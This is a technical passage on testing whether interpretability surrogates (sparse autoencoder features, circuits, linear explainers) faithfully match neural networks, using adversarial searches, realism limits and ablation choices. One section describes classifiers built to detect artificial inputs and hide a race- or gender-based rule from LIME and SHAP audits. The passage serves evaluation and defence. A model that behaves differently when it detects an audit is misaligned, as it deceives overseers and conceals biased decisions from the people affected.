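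Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, compared revised explanations of features with first attempts. Their agent tests each explanation on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls, then ranks the candidates on seven measures. A revised explanation ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revision helps, because up to four revised explanations competed with each first attempt. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

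Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's first explanation described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. When the agent tested that explanation on new prompts, it found that the feature responded to informal French phrasing, which the explanation did not mention.

Counterexamples may matter most for explanations that name something abstract, such as reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that sparse features that seem to represent reasoning may only be detecting simple patterns that occur alongside it. The paper recommends trying to refute a "reasoning" label before relying on it.

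### Small edits that change a sparse autoencoder's features

Li and colleagues searched for single-token changes that alter which features are active. The goal of an *untargeted* search is to move the features as far as possible from those of the starting sentence, while a *targeted* search is meant to match the features of an unrelated sentence. Either search can aim to change the whole set of active features or to switch one chosen feature on or off.

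The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with pairs of sentences from different categories, such as business and sports headlines. Each sentence had a separate search at every token, plus one that added a token at the end, and the results were averaged.

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, the untargeted search cut the overlap with the starting sentence's features to roughly 20–30%. The targeted search nearly doubled the overlap with the features of the unrelated sentence it was aiming for. When the search targeted one feature, it succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when it tried to switch them off. It consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of them never activate on any input. These figures are averages over positions, so the best single position must do at least as well, and a tester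 interested in the maximum would report the result at that position.

Ordinary rewording changed the features much less. Li and colleagues had a language model make 50 versions of each sentence, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original features was 66–73%, and none of the replacements switched a selected feature on or off. Testing only synonyms would have made individual features look stable.

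Changing a single token isn't always a small edit, though. The news headlines were only 5 to 10 tokens long, so one token was at least a tenth of the text. Li and colleagues assume that small edits change the meaning only a little, but changing "rather dull" to "hardly dull" reverses it. If the meaning changes, the features should change too.

They made two checks on the original network. First, they trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to recognize the category of a sentence, such as whether a headline was about business. The classifier missed the category 0 to 4.5 percentage points more often after the edits. Second, they compared the network's summaries of the original and edited sentences. The summaries sometimes differed but rarely reflected the new token.

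These checks show that the broad topic survived, but they don't compare the network's output probabilities before and after the edit. A classifier that answers one yes-or-no question can stay correct while much else in the activation changes. The study shows that one token can greatly change which features are active, but not how often the original network's output stayed the same.

### Surrogate failure or unstable original

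A surrogate that produces the same kind of output as the original network has to match it even where the network is unstable. Suppose replacing "dull" with "tedious" raises the network's probability of a positive review from 0.08 to 0.60, although the two words mean nearly the same thing. A faithful surrogate has to make the same jump. If the word-list surrogate stays at 0.12, its prediction is more sensible than the network's, but the new sentence is still a counterexample.

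The ambiguity arises with feature overlap, which compares the surrogate with itself. Counting how often the original network's answer changes resolves part of the ambiguity. Ladner and Althoff measured a 21% rate of answer changes for one-synonym rewordings. At that rate, if the features change a lot on 60 of 100 rewordings, the original network's answer stays the same on at least 39 of those 60.

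To find the cause, the tester needs three more measurements for each rewording: how much the original network's output changes, how much the layer's activation changes, and how well the sparse autoencoder reconstructs the new activation. The table applies to rewordings that greatly change which features are active.

| Reconstruction | Layer's activation | Original's output | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
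| poor | any | any | the surrogate doesn't represent the new activation |
| good | hardly changes | hardly changes | the surrogate describes nearly the same activation with different features |
| good | changes a lot | hardly changes | the layer is sensitive to wording, and the features follow it |
| good | changes a lot | changes a lot | the original is unstable, and the features follow it |

"A lot" needs a reference point, such as the change between two unrelated sentences. For the second row, it also helps to put both reconstructions back into the network. If the rest of the network produces the same output from each, the surrogate still predicts the output correctly, and the problem is in reading meaning into the list of features.

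A search can also aim at surrogate failures from the start. Li and colleagues limit how much the text may change, but not how much the original's output may change. The tester can add that limit by maximizing the change in features subject to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) \le \kappa,$$

where $x$ is the starting sentence, $x'$ the edited one and $\kappa$ a small allowance, such as 0.005 nats. In a greedy search this only means discarding any swap that breaks the limit before choosing the best of the rest. It costs no extra runs, because the tester has to run the original on every candidate anyway.

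## Keeping the search to realistic inputs

A search for the largest disagreement often ends at inputs unlike any real data, such as images of static. Training doesn't determine the network's output on these inputs, so the output is close to arbitrary and a simple surrogate is unlikely to match it. *VeriFlow* (2024) used a verifier to look for flaws in a digit classifier. When the search allowed any image, the verifier's counterexamples were noise that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Restricting the search with a model of the training data produced odd but recognizable digits instead.

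But if the limit is too tight, the search can miss failures that matter. A search that only swapped synonyms, for example, would have missed "hardly" in the film review.

### Limits that a person writes down

The simplest limit is a small ball around a real input. On photographs, each pixel may typically change by up to 16 of its 255 levels, according to Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. Enforcing the limit takes almost no computation. Testers of image classifiers use the ball mainly because a barely changed photo of a dog still shows a dog, so they know the right answer for each new image. In a fidelity test, the original network supplies the right answer for any input, so the tester can allow much larger changes.

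The ball contains only near copies of images the tester already has, so a search inside it can miss important differences. Suppose a network tells palaces from castles by whether the sky is cloudy, while the surrogate uses only towers and windows. Changing each pixel by up to 16 levels can't turn a blue sky grey, so the search never exposes the difference. Inputs inside the ball can also be unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, note that this kind of pixel noise rarely occurs in the field unless a camera malfunctions.

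For a table of measurements, the tester can write rules that set a range for each feature, require whole numbers for counts, and keep features consistent with each other, such as a diagnosis date later than the date of birth. Checking inputs against the rules takes little compute, but someone who knows the data has to write them. Ranges alone allow combinations that never occur, such as an adult's weight with an infant's age. Ranges copied from the training data can exclude rare real cases, such as the patient with a body temperature of 27°C whom Wei and colleagues wanted to include.

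Good rules about how an input may change are harder to write. DeepXplore can restrict its search to changing the lighting, covering a small patch or brightening random squares. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) ran the resulting images for four digit classifiers through an automatic realism filter. It rejected over 90% of the images with a covered patch and under 1% of those with brightened squares.

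Filling in a template keeps text realistic. The tool DeepJanus similarly keeps handwritten digits realistic by representing each one as a set of curves and moving their control points, so the results still look like pen strokes. The method needs a good representation of the domain, though. When Riccio and Tonella applied it to photographs of house numbers, it produced black-and-white outlines, and they found no workable representation for complex photographs.

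### Searching inside a generative model

A generative model turns random numbers into new inputs that resemble its training data. The tester can search over those numbers, as Reznik and colleagues did, or over the generator's internal activations. To find inputs where a surrogate and the original network disagree, the tester follows the gradient of the disagreement score back through both of them and the generator.

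Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, and adjusted the activations in the first six of its 18 layers. These early layers control high-level properties more than fine texture. To measure what the search could find, they trained a known fault into each of eight classifiers. One learned to answer "palace" under a clear sky and "castle" under a cloudy one. They generated 200 tests per classifier, each taking 0.8 minutes on average, and counted the tests that visibly showed the fault.

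For the sky, the fault showed in 67% of tests in one direction and 73% in the other. Across all eight faults, the share ranged from 9% to 94%. Dunn and colleagues graded the images themselves, so the exact shares are debatable, but a search confined to the usual limits on pixel changes can't find such faults. In a separate check, all 1,000 generated images lay outside those limits.

The generated images also exposed a different kind of fault. Dunn and colleagues created tests against one classifier, then ran them on two others trained to resist small pixel changes. These two classified 53–56% of the pixel-based tests correctly but only 24–27% of the generated ones.

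A search that relies on a generator can miss realistic inputs that the generator rarely produces. One classifier learned to call a fruit an orange if it had leaves and a lemon if it didn't. Tests that started from oranges revealed this 69% of the time, but tests that started from lemons revealed it only 11% of the time, most likely because the generator seldom produces lemons with leaves. The tester also has to find or train a generator for the domain, which may be impractical for a small dataset.

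### Rejecting unlikely inputs

A density model estimates how likely an input is under the distribution of the training data. Dola and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less well, so the probability it gives to the original image, $p(x)$, serves as a realism score. For a surrogate, the search would maximize

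$$D(f(x), g(x)) + \lambda\,p(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on realism, and would keep a counterexample only if $p(x)$ is above a threshold. Dola and colleagues set the threshold where it best separated real digits from images of something else, such as clothing. With house numbers as the real data and photographs of animals and vehicles as the others, the filter still rejected 2.4% of the real images and accepted 6.2% of the others.

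They applied the filter to images from three testing tools, including DeepXplore, and it rejected 42% on average. They then added the realism term to DeepXplore's search. From the same 200 starting images, the new search found 5.6 times as many acceptable tests as the old one for digit classifiers and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per acceptable test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The old search spent much of its time on images that the filter rejected. For one digit classifier, the old search produced one acceptable test and the new search produced 29.

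These gains include only images that the filter accepts, and the filter can be wrong. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with another density model, it rejected all the images that the tool DLFuzz generated for one digit classifier, whereas the autoencoder had rejected under 1% of them.

A more basic problem is that a density model can assign a higher likelihood to images unlike any in its training set than to new images of the kind it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image,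 the gap is about 3,300 bits. They found the same pattern with two other types of density model. A likelihood threshold that admits ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore admit the house numbers too.

Later filters correct for this with mixed success. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several on the same pair of datasets, scoring each by the chance that it ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. One filter scored 0.91 on house numbers at normal brightness but 0.30, worse than guessing, when the images were dimmed to a fifth of that brightness. Another scored above 0.94 at every brightness tested.

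Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic filters with the judgement of 220 people, on images from five testing tools. The filters agreed with people 78% of the time, but did much worse on some sets of images. On DeepXplore's images, the better filter rejected 60 of the 75 in which people recognized a digit and accepted all 18 in which they recognized none. The filters also rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers that people could read. On a set of complex photographs, both filters instead accepted images that people saw as an incoherent patchwork, but the sample was only 20 images, and people agreed on just half of them.

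If the realism score is part of what a search maximizes, the search can move towards inputs that the realism filter wrongly accepts. The filter's error rate on ordinary images therefore probably understates its error rate on search results. It is safer to judge the results with a different filter from the one that guided the search, or with people.

### Penalizing improbable text

For text, the usual realism score is *cross-entropy*, the average number of nats of surprise per token under a language model:

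$$C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The search then maximizes $D(f(t), g(t)) - \lambda\,C(t)$. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used this method in *Fluent dreaming for language models* to find text that strongly activates a neuron, replacing $D$ with the neuron's activation. No single $\lambda$ suits every neuron, so they kept eight prompts at once, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. The results range from fairly natural text with low activations to gibberish with high ones, and the tester chooses among them afterwards.

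Real 12-token passages had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below about 6 as plausibly within the distribution of real text. They searched 500 million tokens of real text for the strongest activations of a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". Optimized prompts with a cross-entropy of 4 activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than the real text did.

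A run took about 200 seconds on one GPU, but the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 random starts. The search changes one token at a time, so it also gets stuck on two-token words where changing either token alone makes the text less fluent.

The cut-off accepts some strange text, such as the prompt "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which has a cross-entropy of about 5.3. The penalty also discourages the misspellings that real users make, even though the neuron responded strongly to "exmaple". If the cross-entropy of real passages follows a normal curve, the cut-off would also reject about 2% of them.

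The penalty weakens the search. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which optimizes prompts to have the same effect as a given one, reports that adding a fluency penalty made the match worse. *ADAPT* (2026) describes two newer versions of Thompson and colleagues' method that aim to produce better text without losing the effect. One regularly asks a large language model for variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that matter most and has another model rewrite the words around them.

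Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that push the network's internal state in randomly chosen directions. Optimized prompts beat the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text when cross-entropy was unlimited, but did slightly worse when it was limited to 6. A tester should therefore run both models on as much real text as the budget allows before optimizing fluent text. Every counterexample found this way is realistic, and the tester can reuse the original network's stored outputs to test later surrogates.

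### Checking counterexamples with people and data

Every automatic filter makes mistakes, so a person should check the counterexamples before reporting them as realistic. Riccio and Tonella showed each image to two people and asked which digit or object it showed, with "none" as an option. Each survey included one trivial image to catch inattentive people. They discarded images when the pair disagreed about validity, which removed about a quarter to a third of each tool's house-number images. Someone testing a surrogate should instead report such images as disputed, and should include some real inputs to measure how often reviewers reject real ones.

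Reviewers checking inputs for a surrogate should judge whether each input could reach the system, not whether a person can recognize it. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that adds artificial snow to photographs of South Korean power equipment to test its software for Canadian conditions. Experts called some images invalid because the snow hid the equipment completely, and others because the snowflakes made no sense. Real blizzards do hide equipment, so an image of the first kind may still reach the system even if nobody can label it.

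Ghobari and colleagues reduced reviewing time by training a small classifier on 13 measures of how an altered image differs from its original. A person reviews an image only when the classifier's confidence is low, and the classifier then retrains on the answers. It was right 97% of the time on average across a set of power-grid images and a public dataset.

A tester can use real data to settle some cases that human reviewers can't. If the search finds "The plot was hardly dull", the tester can pull every real review that contains "hardly" and run both models on them. If the models disagree on those reviews too, the failure is realistic, and the share of reviews with this disagreement shows how common it is. If a million reviews contain no similar case, the counterexample probably matters little to present users.

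### An original that behaves differently on artificial inputs

Unrealistic inputs can also hide a disagreement. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain a single prediction by fitting a simple linear surrogate around it. To get data for the fit, they change the features of the input at random and record the original's outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that exploit this. A detector judges whether an input looks like real data. If it does, the classifier uses a biased rule $f$, and otherwise it uses a harmless rule $\psi$:

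$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The biased rule depended only on race or gender. The harmless rule used one feature unrelated to race, except on the credit data, where it used the loan rate as a share of income. Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), to tell real records from randomly altered ones. They built a separate version of the classifier against each explanation method.

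| Data | Bias hidden from LIME | Bias hidden from SHAP | Agreement with biased rule (LIME version) | Agreement with biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The bias columns give the share of test records for which the explanation no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature. The agreement columns give how often the classifier followed the biased rule on real records held out from training. The LIME version was fully biased on real records, but nearly all of its explanations ranked another feature above race and gender.

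The attack's success depends on the detector's accuracy. Against LIME, the attack worked once the detector's F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, passed about 0.8. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45, but hiding the bias completely required a very accurate detector. Classifiers built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so someone who used both methods might notice the conflict. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to counter the attack.

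Comparing the surrogate with the classifier on real records would expose their disagreement. In the COMPAS data, 51.4% of defendants are African American. A surrogate that followed only the unrelated feature would agree with the race-based rule on about half of real defendants, even though it matches the classifier almost perfectly on altered records. A search that starts from real records and changes several features at random would miss this disagreement because its inputs would quickly stop looking real, so the tester has to score the unaltered records too.

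A network can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, without anyone intending it, because training never constrained its behaviour on the artificial ones. Agreement between the surrogate and the network on artificial inputs is therefore weak evidence that they agree in use.

### Whether unrealistic counterexamples matter

Riccio and Tonella consider invalid inputs an unreliable basis for judging a system. Ghobari and colleagues add that such inputs produce errors that would never occur in operation and take time away from finding real ones. Disagreements on random noise also don't help distinguish a good surrogate from a bad one, because almost any readable surrogate will disagree with a large network on some noise input.

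Dunn and colleagues argue that unrealistic inputs can also reveal flaws. If a classifier recognizes an unrealistic palace as a palace but calls it a castle once clouds appear in the sky, something is wrong with how it decides. Thompson and colleagues found that prompts containing several variants at once, such as "ie example, if", strongly activated the neuron they studied. People don't write this way, but the result suggests that the neuron combines evidence from several phrases, which an explanation based only on ordinary text might miss. Real inputs can also come to differ from the training data, and some users choose odd inputs on purpose.

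Both sides are partly right. An unrealistic input is informative when it changes something meaningful and both models still respond sensibly to the rest of it. The cloudy palace meets this standard, unlike static. A tester can also check how close the problem comes to real inputs by moving the counterexample step by step towards the nearest one and noting where the disagreement disappears. If it persists almost all the way, a small change in the data could expose the problem.

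How much realism the search needs depends on what people claim about the surrogate.

| Claim | Inputs to search |
|---|---|
| The surrogate matches the network for current users | recent real inputs |
| It will still match next year, or in another hospital | real inputs plus rare and shifted ones, from rules, generators or other sites |
| It shows which features the network uses | inputs that change one feature and hold the others fixed, even if the combination never occurs |
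| Nobody can exploit the differences | everything the system accepts, including noise |

To test a claim about which features a network uses, the search has to include unrealistic inputs, because features that vary together in real data, such as race and criminal history, can stand in for each other. Testing a claim about misuse requires noise inputs, because an attacker can send them. For a circuit, the tester also has to decide whether to keep the patch input realistic. A formal proof requires the input domain to be defined as a precise mathematical set.

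### Reporting results from real data outward

One search can't serve all four claims, because a search over everything tends to return whatever noise is easiest to find. The tester can instead search a series of domains, each containing the one before:

1. Run both models on real inputs that played no part in building the surrogate. Report the disagreement rate, its upper limit and the worst score.
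2. Search the small changes that could plausibly occur, using a ball, rules or a template.
3. Add inputs from a generator or a fluent-text search. Report how many counterexamples reviewers accepted, rejected or disputed.
4. Remove the realism limit and search everything the system accepts.

Each search needs its own budget and should start from both new inputs and the best inputs from the previous search. The true maximum can't fall as the domain grows, so a wider search that returns a lower score than a narrower one has missed a higher-scoring input. Only the first step gives a disagreement rate, unless the tester states a distribution for the later steps.

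The earlier two-input example, with $g = x_1$ and $f = x_1 - 5\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.86)$, shows what we can learn from such a report. Suppose $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1.87 in all real data, and some real inputs reach this limit.

| Domain | Largest $x_1 + x_2$ | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| real data | 1.87 | 0.05 |
| each input within 0.02 of real data | 1.91 | 0.25 |
| the whole square | 2.00 | 0.70 |

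With a tolerance of 0.1, the surrogate is faithful on the real data but fails if both inputs rise by just 0.02. Anyone relying on it should therefore watch for new inputs with $x_1 + x_2$ above 1.88, where the disagreement exceeds the tolerance.

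## Testing circuits on their worst inputs and ablations

A decision tree's output depends only on the input, but a circuit's output also depends on what the tester puts in place of everything outside it. A search for counterexamples can therefore vary two more things: the patch input that supplies the replacement values, and the choice of which outside components to replace and how far. Let $m$ be a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each outside connection, where 1 leaves the connection alone and 0 replaces its value completely. The search then tries to maximize

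$$D\big(f(x),\; C(x, \tilde{x}, m)\big)$$

over the input $x$, the patch input $\tilde{x}$ and the mask $m$. Most circuit tests set every number in $m$ to 0 and average the score over a set of prompts. If every number is 1, the circuit is the whole network and the score is zero.

For a language model, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are text, so a search over them has to try whole tokens. The mask's values can change by small amounts, so gradient ascent works on them directly.

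### Resample ablation step by step

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, and later components read from that total. The input to any component is therefore a sum of contributions from all the earlier ones, and the tester can replace one contribution without touching the others. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, whose *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* uses this method, treat each contribution as a connection that is either inside or outside the circuit. The procedure has four steps:

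1. Run the network on the patch input $\tilde{x}$ and store every component's output.
2. Run it again on $x$. Before a component $Y$ reads its input, find each earlier component $X$ whose connection to $Y$ is outside the circuit. Subtract $X$'s contribution and add the stored one from $\tilde{x}$.
3. Leave the connections inside the circuit alone, so that they carry whatever $X$ outputs in this second run.
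4. Compare the final output with the original network's output on $x$.

With a mask, step 2 gives $Y$ a mixture, $m\,X(x) + (1-m)\,X(\tilde{x})$, instead of the stored value alone.

Suppose that the network's logit for "Mary" is 5 higher than its logit for "John", and that 4 of this difference comes from a component in the circuit and 1 from a component outside it. If the outside component contributes 0.8 on the patch input, the circuit's logit difference is 4.8 and the disagreement is 0.2. If it contributes −2 on another patch input, the circuit's logit difference is 2 and the disagreement is 3. Moving the outside component's contribution only halfway from 1 to −2 gives a logit difference of 3.5.

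Resampling removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. If both sentences end with someone giving an object to someone, the components outside the circuit still carry the information that a recipient should come next. The circuit can use that information even if it couldn't compute it alone.

### Swaps that a hypothesis allows

Resample ablation tests whether the components outside the circuit matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests claims about what the components inside the circuit do. Such a claim implies that some activations are interchangeable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should not change the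 network's output. Causal scrubbing makes random swaps of this kind inside and outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. Redwood Research applied the test to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced.

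If the hypothesis is right, every swap it allows is harmless, so an opponent can choose the swaps instead of drawing them at random. Suppose the evenness component responds normally to every even number below 100 except 0. A random swap among these 50 numbers brings in the activation for 0 only 2% of the time, so the average result hardly changes, but an opponent who tries all 50 finds the failure. A weaker hypothesis, such as that the component represents the exact number, could avoid refutation because it allows no swaps between different numbers. However, it would explain much less about how the network simplifies its input.

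The complete version of causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test intractable. Later circuit studies mostly use simpler tests that measure whether a connection matters, but not what information it carries.

### Three circuits on a million pairs

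uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits with resample ablation. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small names the person who receives an object. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model with only attention layers, names the next undescribed parameter of a Python function. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94.

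Each circuit's KL divergence from the original network was recorded for all one million pairings of 1,000 inputs with 1,000 patch inputs.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired inputs and patch inputs more freely than the original datasets did. In the IOI dataset, for instance, the patch sentence kept the input's place and object and changed only the names, but they let any patch sentence go with any input. In a separate run, they drew a million pairs that followed the original rules.

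| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the original network is almost certain of a name, a KL of 5 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about 0.7%. With free pairing, the IOI circuit therefore fails on typical pairs, not only on the worst ones. With the original pairing, the mean KL is a moderate 0.59, but the worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above it, which an evaluation that reported only the mean would have missed.

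The study samples pairs and reports the highest scores without optimizing the inputs, so each number in the last column is a lower bound on the circuit's true maximum score. The samples also have little variety, since the IOI sentences use only eight objects. A tester could start a greedy search from the worst pair found, swapping names, places and objects in either sentence.

One objection to free pairing is that the circuit's discoverers never claimed it would match the network when sentences are paired freely. In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention the place or the object. It says that some attention heads find names, others detect which name occurs twice, and others suppress that name. If that is the whole mechanism, a patch sentence with a different place should do no harm. This is a good reply to someone who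 defends the explanation. Someone who claims only that the circuit completes the task when the rest of the sentence stays the same can reject the free pairs, but still has to explain the 8.83.

### Patterns among the worst pairs

In the input sentence of the IOI pair with the largest KL, Sean and Tiffany go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. The original network's top answer is "Tiffany", by more than five logits. The patch sentence is about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden with a drink. The circuit's top three answers are "them", "the" and "Daniel".

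uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst inputs involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. When they grouped the million pairs by object, kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the highest percentiles, although some other objects did badly too.

The ten worst free pairs fit this suggestion only partly, because four of them involve a basketball. In these pairs, the missing name is always one usually given to women and the patch sentence names only men, so gender could be the cause. The ten worst pairs for the original pairing again suggest romance, since eight of them involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, and the missing name is usually a man's. In all ten, the circuit's top answer is the giver, as if Jacob had given a necklace to Jacob. But all ten use the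 same sentence template, which could also matter. A tester can separate these explanations by changing the object, the names and the template one at a time and running the circuit on each version.

For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst free pairs share one patch input, a function whose parameters include `file`, `filename` and `files`. In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which isn't a parameter of the function it is supposed to complete. Only 1,000 of the million pairs use that patch input, so its seven appearances can't be due to chance. A component outside the circuit probably passes on the patch function's parameter names. However, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso couldn't confirm a general pattern statistically, and the problem may be specific to this patch function.

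The worst greater-than pairs have a mostly innocent explanation. They combine an input with a late year, such as 1694, and a patch input whose year ends in 01. Only five completions are valid after 94, but 98 are valid after 01. If the original spreads its probability evenly over the five, and the circuit spreads it over the 98, the KL is

$$\ln\frac{98}{5} \approx 2.98.$$

This explains why such pairs come out worst, but it accounts for only part of the worst pair's score of 5.31. The circuit must be making another error there, perhaps giving probability to tokens that aren't years. Its most likely answer still matches the original's in all ten of the worst free pairs.

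With the original pairing, the greater-than circuit does well everywhere, with only small differences from the original network. After "1520 to 15", the network's top answers are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the circuit leaves out whatever makes the network rank round years higher.

### The choice of ablation changes the verdict

A tester who finds a bad pair under resample ablation may find nothing wrong with the same circuit under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues list six choices in a circuit test, including whether to replace a component's whole output or single connections, what value to put in, and whether to make the replacement at every token position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

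Miller and colleagues then repeated the test of the IOI circuit with different ablation methods. The circuit's discoverers had replaced whole attention heads with mean values, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the original network's logit difference between the right and wrong names. Replacing single connections instead raised the score substantially, with a median well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean values, and ablating every position gave lower scores still. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

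A score of 100% means the circuit matches the original, so 130% is as much an error as 70%. For the IOI circuit, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators can produce such extremes, so they aren't good evidence of large errors, but even the middle half of the prompts had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit can look faithful on average because very high and very low scores balance out, and they encourage researchers to report the worst case too.

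The replacement value can supply a wrong answer. One circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with mean values, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they instead used activations from prompts about athletes who play a different sport, accuracy was 0%. That score is due more to the choice of prompts than to the circuit. The researchers who found this circuit were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't contradict them.

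Which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation, even when we know exactly how the network works. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection from the input to an attention head that uses only the token's position. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resampling preserves it, since position 3 is position 3 in both inputs, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. An earlier comparison had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct, which lowered the scores of three automatic methods that find circuits by resampling. Measured against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

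They conclude that choosing an ablation is partly choosing a task. Zero ablation suits a tester who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that decision as given. A counterexample found under zero ablation doesn't refute a claim about mean ablation, so the tester needs to state the permitted ablations, as well as the input domain, before the search.

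### What mean ablation leaves untested

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers that complete Python code. Most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and circuits are small. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quote, they removed components until they had the smallest circuit that still did the task well. They removed a component by fixing it at its average value over the pretraining data. As a further check, they removed only the circuit and kept the rest of the network, which severely damaged performance.

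They say openly that these checks fall short of causal scrubbing, which sets two conditions:

- Any two values of a component that the explanation treats as the same should be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues could satisfy this for some tasks but not for others.
- Any value that an irrelevant component takes on the pretraining data should be an acceptable replacement. Mean ablation tries only one value, the average. In early experiments they found the full condition much harder to satisfy.

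Mean ablation can miss a failure. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 0 on 99% of tokens and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, and replacing its output with that value may do no harm. Resampling would use a 10 in about one draw in a hundred, and an adversary would use it every time.

Gao and colleagues argue that the loss of rigour isn't so bad, because an unusual average value matters only if the circuit depends on the component, and then it should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This is a reasonable defence of an average score, but a worst-case search looks for the exceptions. Gao and colleagues' circuits also had to reach a target loss on the right answers, after a small adjustment to the final logits, but did not have to match the original network's output. A circuit could therefore meet the target and still disagree with the original on prompts that the original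 gets wrong.

Their best argument for mean ablation is that resampling also misses some errors. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so resampling between them never disturbs the part of the network that copies the name, and the test can't detect whether the circuit leaves that part out. Replacing activations with their mean over the pretraining data does disturb it. Pairing inputs and patch inputs freely, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did, would also vary the name.

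One circuit was also used to predict the complete model's mistakes. It decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment should have the opposite effect. The complete model made both mistakes. Very long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting where the original goes wrong is stronger evidence for a surrogate than matching it on routine inputs, although these two predictions concern only the averaging step.

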